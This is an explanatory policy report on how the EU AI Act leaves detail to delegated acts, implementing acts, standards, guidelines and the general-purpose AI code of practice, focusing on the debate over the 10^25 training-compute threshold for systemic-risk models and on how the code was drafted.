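# Codes of practice, guidance and delegated acts as ways to update AI rules

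## How AI statutes leave detail to later instruments

Legislatures that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually put the main duties in a statute and leave much of the technical detail to secondary instruments. A secondary instrument is any rule or guidance that an executive or expert body makes under an existing statute, such as a ministry's decree or a regulator's guidance. Some bind companies as firmly as the statute does. Others are formally only advice, though a company that ignores them may have to explain why.

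The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, relies heavily on later instruments. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, takes up six of its 113 articles. Most of what a developer of such a model has to do from week to week is set out in later documents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote some of them, and outside experts wrote the most detailed one.

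### Why technical detail in a statute ages

Changing a statute takes a long time because several institutions have to agree on the same text. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt it. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, and ChatGPT came out during that time.

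Numbers are the part of a statute that goes out of date fastest. The Act contains one important number, a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used to train a model. Above it, the law presumes that a model has unusually high capabilities. Computation is only a stand-in for capability, and in the Act's preamble (the European Commission's *Recital 111*) the legislators called it one of several relevant approximations. They described the threshold as "initial" and wrote that it should move with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

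As training methods and hardware improve, a fixed computation threshold can misclassify models in both directions. If a new training method achieves the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a model that would once have needed 2 × 10^25 operations needs only 2 × 10^24 and falls below the 10^25 threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold also covers some models that are by then unremarkable.

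A statute's assumptions can also become outdated, and they are harder to fix than its numbers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the Act copes with AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals through long sequences of actions with little human oversight. Legislators finished the Act before agents came into wide use. According to the article, they assumed that a system has clear boundaries once deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible for it have clearly separate roles. Agents strain all three assumptions. The article also found that the code of practice under the Act, which came a year later, requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little. Experts could therefore fill part of the gap without a new statute, but they probably cannot fix the part that lies in the Act's basic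 categories.

Whether slow rule-making does damage depends on the warning time, which is the time between a credible warning and serious harm. A new rule helps against the first wave of harm only if it can be written, and companies can comply with it, within the warning time. A statute that takes three years is fast enough if the warning time is ten years, but too late if it is six months. In the second case, protection has to come from an instrument that officials can change in weeks, or from a duty already in force that is broad enough to cover the new danger.

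A broad duty, such as a duty to mitigate serious risks, does not go out of date when a new risk appears. But nobody can tell in advance exactly what it requires, so a regulator who wants to fine a company for breaching it has to argue both what the standard is and that the company failed to meet it. Detailed rules avoid this problem but become outdated.

Article 5 of the Act lists AI practices that are illegal in the EU. The Commission cannot add to the list by itself, so adding a ban means taking the slow route of passing a new statute. When apps that produce fake nude images of real people spread, the Parliament and the Council banned them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI for short. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

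### The AI Act and its late chapter on general-purpose models

Like the European Commission's 2021 proposal, the final AI Act regulates AI mainly by use, sorting systems by risk. It bans some practices outright; the Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit, must meet strict requirements. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have almost no duties.

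A general-purpose AI model fits badly into such a scheme because it can perform a wide range of tasks and so has no single use by which to classify it. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* more bluntly describes the rules as a late insertion, made in response to a technology that became popular only in 2022. In its account, member states had little time to agree, and their compromise provided a bare minimum of protection and left much of the content to guidance, secondary sources and the courts.

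Chapter V of the Act has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. A stricter tier covers systemic-risk models, whose capabilities or impact could cause society-wide harm. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes for any model above the computing threshold. The European Commission can also place individual models in this tier, based on criteria such as their number of users, their autonomy and the tools they can use.

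The Commission alone supervises the providers of these models. It does so through the AI Office, which also organises the codes of practice. Every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to belong in the stricter tier, but the Commission decides whether to act. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

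Legislators may leave a question open because nobody yet knows the answer, or because they cannot agree on one. The Act shows signs of both. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when the technology makes that necessary, which seems to reflect uncertainty about a measurement. The duties themselves are thin, which fits the MediaLaws account of a rushed compromise, though that is one commentator's reading. Experts are well placed to settle questions of measurement, but if they settle a question on which elected politicians failed to agree, they make a political choice in the politicians' place.

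### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

An EU regulation, such as the AI Act or the Digital Omnibus on AI, binds companies in every member state without the need for a national law. The EU treaties reserve a law's essential elements, meaning its basic political choices, for the legislature, so the Commission cannot decide them on its own.

A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Either the Parliament or the Council can veto it.

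An implementing act, under Article 291 TFEU, is also binding, but it only sets uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission adopts it under the control of a committee of member states, and the Parliament has no veto. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) shows how consequential these conditions can be. Under its procedures for evaluating general-purpose models and imposing fines, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

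A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it complies with the matching legal duties unless someone shows otherwise. Late standards can also delay the rules they support. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

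Guidelines are a public, non-binding statement of how the Commission reads the law and will apply it.

Under the AI Act, experts and stakeholders draft codes of practice, which companies may voluntarily sign and use to show compliance. The Commission publishes an adequacy assessment of whether a code covers the legal obligations it serves. The European Union stated in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so MediaLaws was wrong to describe signing as a route to a presumption of compliance. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by implementing act. If the AI Office finds the code for general-purpose models inadequate, the Commission may still write common rules by implementing act, and these would also bind companies that had not signed the code.

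| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can block it | Does it bind? | One thing in the AI Act it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Parliament or Council | Yes | The list of banned practices |
| Delegated act | Commission, after consulting member states' experts | Parliament or Council | Yes | The computing threshold |
| Implementing act | Commission | Committee of member states | Yes | How the Commission evaluates a model before a possible fine |
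| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The bodies' own members; the Commission, by not publishing the reference in the EU's Official Journal | No, but it gives a presumption of conformity | How a provider of high-risk systems shows that its quality management is adequate |
| Guidelines | Commission, which must involve the AI Board | Nobody outside the Commission | No | The Commission's view of when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider |
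| Code of practice | Outside experts, with comments from stakeholders and support from the AI Office | Commission, by finding it inadequate; any company can decline to sign | No | The tests and safeguards that signatories use |

An instrument's legal rank is a poor guide to how much it matters in practice. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and pointed companies to the code of practice instead. Companies with the most capable models therefore rely mainly on the code from day to day, even though it is at the bottom of the table.

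### One duty, from statute to practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". They must also evaluate their models, partly by attacking them as an adversary would, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not list the risks, define an acceptable level of risk or set a timetable for testing.

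An imaginary company, Firm A, trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell access to it in the EU. That total includes pre-training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. It exceeds the computing threshold, so the law presumes that Firm A bears the duty in Article 55. If the Commission had already raised the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, the presumption would not apply to Firm A, even though the text of Article 55 would be the same. The Commission could still designate the model individually, but it would have to justify doing so.

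Firm B takes the finished model and trains it a little further for use in law offices. Article 55 does not settle whether Firm B is now a provider with duties of its own, but the Commission's guidelines mostly do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, so Firm B probably does not take on a provider's duties.

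Firm A needs the code of practice to find out what assessing and mitigating risks involve in practice. In *Recital 116*, published by the European Commission, the legislators wrote that codes should help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks and focus on specific measures. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains commitments to assess, reduce and document risks before and after a model's release, with appendices on how to run the evaluations. Firm A can sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance. Otherwise, it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duty.

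A company preparing for these duties in June 2025 could consult the detail only in draft. According to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on the Portuguese government's digital portal, the code was published on 10 July 2025 and the guidelines on 18 July. The template for the public summary of training data followed on 24 July, nine days before Chapter V began to apply.

### Time and control

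When secondary instruments are faster than a statute, it is mainly because fewer people have to agree. The Parliament can block a regulation or a delegated act, but not the other instruments. Member states vote in committee on implementing acts, but only advise on guidelines and codes, through the AI Board. Commission officials, the outside drafters, and the companies and groups that manage to get a hearing have the most influence over a code's wording. Courts may also have less to review, since a non-binding document is hard to challenge.

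The case for each instrument therefore depends on how much time it saves compared with a new statute and who loses control over the rule. Saving a few weeks would hardly justify taking a political choice away from an elected parliament, but saving two years might, if the warning time is short and the Commission uses its power.

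## Delegated acts and the computing threshold for systemic risk

The Commission has had the power to amend the computing threshold since 1 August 2024. By December 2026 it had not used this power, and the threshold still stood at 10^25 operations. The threshold ought to be easy to update, because it is a single number and the Commission must amend it by delegated act when the technology makes that necessary.

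### From draft to binding rule

Most of the rules for making a delegated act are in *Article 97*, which the European Commission publishes online as amended in July 2026. The rest come from an agreement on better law-making that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached in April 2016, and from the Commission's working practice.

Commission officials write a draft and must then consult experts whom the member states designate. The experts advise but do not vote. The Commission normally also puts the draft online for four weeks so that anyone can comment. After revising the text, it adopts the act and immediately notifies the Parliament and the Council.

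The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can stop the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object. The Council needs a qualified majority, so two large member states cannot block an act by themselves. If neither institution objects in time, or both tell the Commission earlier that they will not object, the Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal and it enters into force.

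Only the objection period has a fixed length, so the other durations here are assumptions. The estimate starts from a completed draft and allows four weeks for experts and the public to comment at the same time, four for revision, translation and formal adoption, 13 for objections and one for publication. The total is 22 weeks, or about five months, which is probably the shortest realistic time for a contested act. Extending the objection period would bring it to about eight months. If both institutions waived their right to object four weeks into that period, the act could be in force after three months, but they have little reason to hurry when the subject is controversial. These figures exclude the time for writing the draft, for which the Act sets no deadline.

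The Parliament and the Council also keep control of the power itself. It runs for five years, until the summer of 2029, and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke it at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain. If the Parliament came to regret a new threshold after the objection period, revoking the power would leave that threshold in place and stop the Commission from correcting it, so any further change would need a statute.

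### What else the Commission can change this way

The threshold is one of many things the Commission can change by delegated act. Most of the others concern high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, added two powers to the AI Act and one to the EU's regulation on machinery.

| Provision | What the Commission can change |
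|---|---|
| Article 6(6) and (7) | The conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk rules |
| Article 7(1) and (3) | The list of high-risk uses |
| Article 11(3) | The technical documentation for high-risk systems |
| Article 43(5) and (6) | How companies prove that high-risk systems comply, and when an outside body must check |
| Article 47(5) | The contents of the declaration in which a provider vouches for compliance |
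| Article 51(3) | The computing threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designating a single model as a systemic-risk model |
| Article 53(5) and (6) | What providers of general-purpose models must document, and how they measure it |
| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Which high-risk requirements may be limited because product-safety law already gives equal protection |
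| Article 30(2), added in 2026 | The list of AI system types that determines what each outside assessment body may check |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 8, added in 2026 | Health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

Two of the powers from 2026 have deadlines. The Commission must adopt the acts on overlapping product-safety rules by 2 August 2027, and the machinery acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 51(3) has no deadline. A missed deadline is easy to see, but whether a new threshold has become "necessary" is a judgement that the Commission makes in the first instance. The machinery acts also have a shorter objection period of two months, which can be extended by two. The three-month period in the AI Act is therefore a choice by the legislators, who could shorten it.

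### How the presumption works

Exceeding the computing threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which is the legal test for the systemic-risk tier. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to update the thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art".

The advantage of computation is that a company can work it out early and with simple arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two methods. Their study is one of several by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. One method starts from the hardware:

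training computation = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × training time in seconds × share of the peak actually achieved

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% of its peak. At that rate, it reaches the threshold in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The AI company xAI had a cluster of this size in July 2024, the month before the AI Act entered into force.

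The other method uses the model's number of parameters and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. Training computation is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. That is about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues got from a more detailed calculation.

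Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs in detail because they are so expensive. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically be sure of exceeding the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. The Commission could therefore learn about a model before it exists, though nobody could yet tell the Commission much about the risks.

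To contest the presumption, a provider must attach arguments to its notification demonstrating that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the stricter tier. A company that trained a mediocre model inefficiently, using 2 × 10^25 operations, can show that its test scores lag far behind those of the leading models, but that may not be enough, because a mediocre model with a great many users might still present systemic risk.

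### Designating a single model

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a single model even if it is below the threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Besides autonomy and reach, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used and benchmark results. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

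Designation should be much quicker than moving the threshold, since neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto it and there is no three-month wait. But the Commission has to justify each designation separately. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for reasons that have arisen since.

Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have neither published a list nor publicly designated any model under the AI Act. Its August 2026 announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law. That classification has no bearing on whether the models behind ChatGPT belong in the AI Act's stricter tier.

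### Why the number has not changed

In February 2025, before Chapter V applied, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary, listed three developments that undermined the threshold: more efficient training, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and reinforcement learning. It also raised the possibility of qualitative criteria and described the Commission as under-resourced.

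By then the Commission was already collecting advice on how to classify general-purpose models. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre worked closely with the AI Office to run a pool of experts, which produced six studies (European Commission, 2025). In one, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission published the study with a disclaimer and was not bound by the recommendation.

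Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, in their case to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has one in Article 52, so they presumably wanted something easier to use. The Commission planned to brief the member states at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the subject separate from its broader simplification of EU digital rules.

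As a result of that preference, the simplification, which became the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The Omnibus is the only statute that has amended the AI Act so far. The legislators could have changed the computing threshold themselves in 2026, but the decision stayed with the Commission.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the AI Act. Accounts of the list differ. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had de-prioritised the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model and a method for estimating energy consumption. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex having seen the same document, listed a review of the computing threshold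 as a priority and the systemic-risk criteria as de-prioritised. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission treated its power over the threshold under Article 51(3) separately from its power over the designation criteria under Article 52(4), keeping the review and postponing the criteria. LexisNexis added that it was uncertain whether a de-prioritised item might still come out during the year.

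Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to, and that tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing the computation that models use when they run, still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

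The procedure is too short to explain this, since more than sixteen months passed between the first report of the planned briefing and December 2026, about three times as long as a delegated act needs from a finished draft. Limited staff may be part of the reason. An implementing act on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models was at the top of the February list, and the Commission did adopt that one. Officials may also have worried about legal predictability, because companies plan training runs around a known threshold. Bertuzzi contrasted predictability with adaptability in the April comment. The hardest obstacle is probably that people who agree the threshold is outdated disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

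### Raising or lowering

The main argument for raising the threshold is that training runs are getting larger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in computation for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 103 to 306. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those points would mean about 65 models at the end of 2026.

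Not all 65 models fall under the AI Act, since some are not on the EU market. But the Commission has few people to examine those that do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. If all 65 models were in scope, there would be nearly two for every member of the unit. Some would be models that were impressive in 2023 but are ordinary now, and examining them would leave staff less time for new ones.

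The legal definition also implies that a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as those models improve. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition, without changing, when better models appear.

Efficiency is the argument for lowering it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast it improves by placing many models and many benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. Their estimate is a gain of about sixfold a year. If a capability took 10^25 operations in December 2023, then three years later it would take

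10^25 ÷ 6^3 = 10^25 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 operations.

This is an extrapolation, and the result is sensitive to the assumed rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year from an older study. At twofold a year, the answer is 1.25 × 10^24, which is 27 times as much. The high rate may also not hold for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale and may need ever more computation to show their full benefit. A developer limited to 4.6 × 10^22 operations may therefore gain much less from the new methods than a large company does.

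| Purpose of the threshold | Assumed yearly change | Number for December 2026 that matches 10^25 in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the same distance from the largest training runs | Computation grows fivefold | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Catch the same level of capability | Efficiency doubles | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| Catch the same level of capability | Efficiency grows sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest numbers differ by a factor of about 27,000. Better measurement would not close that gap, because the numbers serve different purposes. The threshold should go up if the tier exists so that the Commission can watch the few most advanced models and learn what is coming, and down if it exists because a certain level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands. Erben and colleagues put this to policymakers as an open question, but they favour the first purpose and would use the threshold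 to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models.

Strict adherence to the second purpose would merge the two tiers, because the lowest number in the table is below 10^23 operations, the figure the Commission's guidelines use to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. A capability can also become less dangerous over time. Erben and colleagues point out that society adapts, for instance when defenders get AI tools of their own. An AI that can find software flaws might be alarming when nobody else has one, but much less so after every software company has used a better one to fix its code. This weakens the case for lowering the threshold with every gain in efficiency, though not by much for dangers against which defences are slow to build.

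The drafting of Article 51 left the choice between the two purposes partly open. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours targeting the leading group, but the reasons for an update in Article 51(3) include "algorithmic improvements", which let weaker developers catch up with less computation. To change the threshold by delegated act, the Commission would have to choose between the two purposes in what looks like a technical adjustment.

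### Would 10^26 be a better line?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that in April 2025 only two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended. It forecasts 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. If the number grew at a steady rate, it would reach about 30 around the end of 2027, as many as exceeded 10^25 in April 2025. If the higher threshold took effect in the spring of 2027, the Commission would have less than a year before that many models exceeded it.

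A more serious objection came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes a further remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figure includes training after pre-training. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

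With the threshold at 10^26, the law would no longer presume that most of Anthropic's 2026 models belong in the stricter tier. A model with high-impact capabilities would still meet the legal test whatever its computation, and its provider would still have to notify the Commission. But if a company disagreed that its model had such capabilities, the Commission would have to prove them itself or designate the model. At 10^25, the burden of proof is on the company. Raising the threshold tenfold would shift that burden to a unit of 36 people for some of the most capable models in the world.

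A threshold of 10^26 operations would also tend to select the wrong models. A company with inefficient methods could use 2 × 10^26 operations on an unremarkable model and fall under the presumption, while a more efficient competitor with a better model stayed below it. Kaplan's figures come from one company, and others may use more computation for similar results, but they still show that 10^26 no longer identifies the leading group, as Erben and colleagues wanted it to. They partly expected this, writing that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

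The statement also casts doubt on the model counts. Few companies publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate it, and according to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, fewer models exceed 10^26 than forecast, and possibly fewer exceed 10^25.

Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would avoid a new delegated act every time the technology changed. But the Commission would need reliable figures for the largest runs, and the public ones look unreliable after Kaplan's correction. Companies would also have trouble planning, because a competitor's training run could change their legal position. The Parliament and the Council could veto the formula once, but not the thresholds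 it later produced. Reviewing the threshold twice a year instead would preserve the veto. However, each new threshold would take effect about when the next review began, because the procedure takes five months. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest training runs would nearly double in those five months.

Some problems would remain wherever the threshold was set. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. The threshold excludes the extra computing in the last method because it does not count as training.

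How training computation is counted matters as much as the threshold itself. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, the total is 10^26 if all ten are added together, but 10^25 if only the largest is counted. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, for practical reasons, but admit that a company could hide computation that way. The choice makes a tenfold difference in this example, the same as the increase they propose for the threshold. Yet the Commission can explain its counting method in guidelines, which the Parliament and the Council cannot veto.

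### Testing capabilities instead

Since the legal test is about capabilities, the obvious alternative to a computing threshold is to measure them. Article 51(1)(a) already provides for "indicators and benchmarks", and Article 51(3) lets the Commission supplement them by delegated act, so it could add a capability test without a new statute. It could draw on six studies by the Joint Research Centre's experts, one of which proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, while another examines a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The Commission probably could not abolish the computing presumption, because Article 51(3) refers to amending the thresholds, and the presumption itself may be an essential element that only the legislature can remove.

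A capability test would identify capable models trained with too little computation to reach the threshold, and it would exclude models that passed the threshold but turned out to be weak. It would also measure improvements from distillation or from spending more computation on each answer, as long as the testers use the model the way its customers will.

The drawbacks of benchmarks are mostly practical. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the Commission would lose its early warning. Ho and colleagues also note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. A list of benchmarks in a delegated act would therefore need updating more often than the computing threshold, which the Commission has so far left unchanged. The single scale that Ho and colleagues built might help, because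 a regulator could replace saturated tests while keeping the scale. The regulator could also define the tier by a model's distance from the best score, which would fit the Act's definition of the leading group quite well. Someone would still have to run the tests, and a company that wants to stay out of the tier has little reason to get the best performance from its model.

A possible compromise is to base the threshold on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model, and loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's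 loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but also saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a regulator who looked only at loss would miss much of what makes a recent model useful or dangerous. Companies also rarely share loss data, and a legal threshold would require all of them to measure loss on the same text.

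A computing threshold and capability tests work better together than either does alone. The Commission could keep the threshold at 10^25 as an early warning that is easy to apply, and use test results to exempt unremarkable models. The rebuttal in Article 52 already allows something like this, but it is too vague for a company to know in advance what would persuade the Commission. A delegated act could specify which benchmarks count in a rebuttal. France and Germany would get much of the relief they want for companies whose models are not near the frontier, and the Commission would not have to prove the capabilities of an efficient frontier model from scratch. This approach would require more testing. Companies could do most of it, but the Commission would have to check enough of it to notice when a provider understates its model's capabilities.

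## How the general-purpose AI code was written, and who shaped it

While the Commission left the computing threshold unchanged, thirteen outside experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Chapter V sets out the duties in so little detail that anyone who influenced the code's wording also influenced what the law requires in practice.

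### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied, and a separate public consultation received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off plenary on 30 September. At the time, the final text was due in April 2025 (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

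Participants joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead the groups and write the text. It chose them for their expertise and independence, and they could not have financial interests in the matter. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

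The code was drafted in rounds, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs published a draft and discussed it online with the working groups. They also held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models and briefed the member states through the AI Board. Participants sent written comments, and the chairs rewrote the text.

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the final code.

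| Version | Published | Comments closed | Written submissions | Rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 | 17 measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 | 19 commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No figure published with the draft | 16 commitments |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None | 10 commitments |

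The falling number of commitments is partly a matter of editing, because the chairs merged some of them.

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out three weeks late. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal analysis, says the chairs delayed it to take account of the comments and make the text legally robust. They then missed the 2 May deadline for the final text by ten weeks.

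### What made the pace possible

The AI Act itself set the 2 May deadline, but the chairs missed it without any immediate consequence, so 2 August 2025, when Chapter V began to apply, probably mattered more. Without a code, companies would have had to comply from that day with duties that nobody had spelled out, so even those that disliked the drafts had some reason to want a finished text. Many companies would have preferred to postpone the duties, but the Commission refused.

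The chairs also drafted the text. Participants could comment on it but not amend it, and they never voted on it. Soder and Prović (2025) point out in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief, that this kind of detail is usually set out in a harmonised standard, which can take years. Members of a standards body have to reach broad agreement, whereas the code's chairs could settle a disagreement by writing the next draft.

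The comment rounds were short. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 days over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. The three rounds took up 60 of the 283 days between the kick-off and publication.

This speed meant the chairs could give less attention to the comments. They had three weeks between the end of the first comment round and the second draft, and received the equivalent of 27 submissions for each of the thirteen experts. In the second draft, the chairs warned participants that a passage might be unchanged simply because they had not got to it yet.

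*The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed saving time in a different way, by splitting the text into separate codes on intellectual property, transparency and risk. The less controversial parts could then have been finished first, and the AI Office could later have updated each code without reopening the others.

### What changed between drafts

The chairs originally planned to attach key performance indicators to the measures so that the AI Office could check whether a company had done what it promised. In their example, a company whose model had capability X would put safeguards Y in place and track them with indicators Z. The second draft included some preliminary indicators. In the third draft, the chairs removed them all, told participants not to expect any in the final code, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

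Indicators would have been the most precise part of the code and probably the first to go out of date. Without them, the code needs fewer updates, but the AI Office has to decide case by case whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which gives the company more room to argue that they are.

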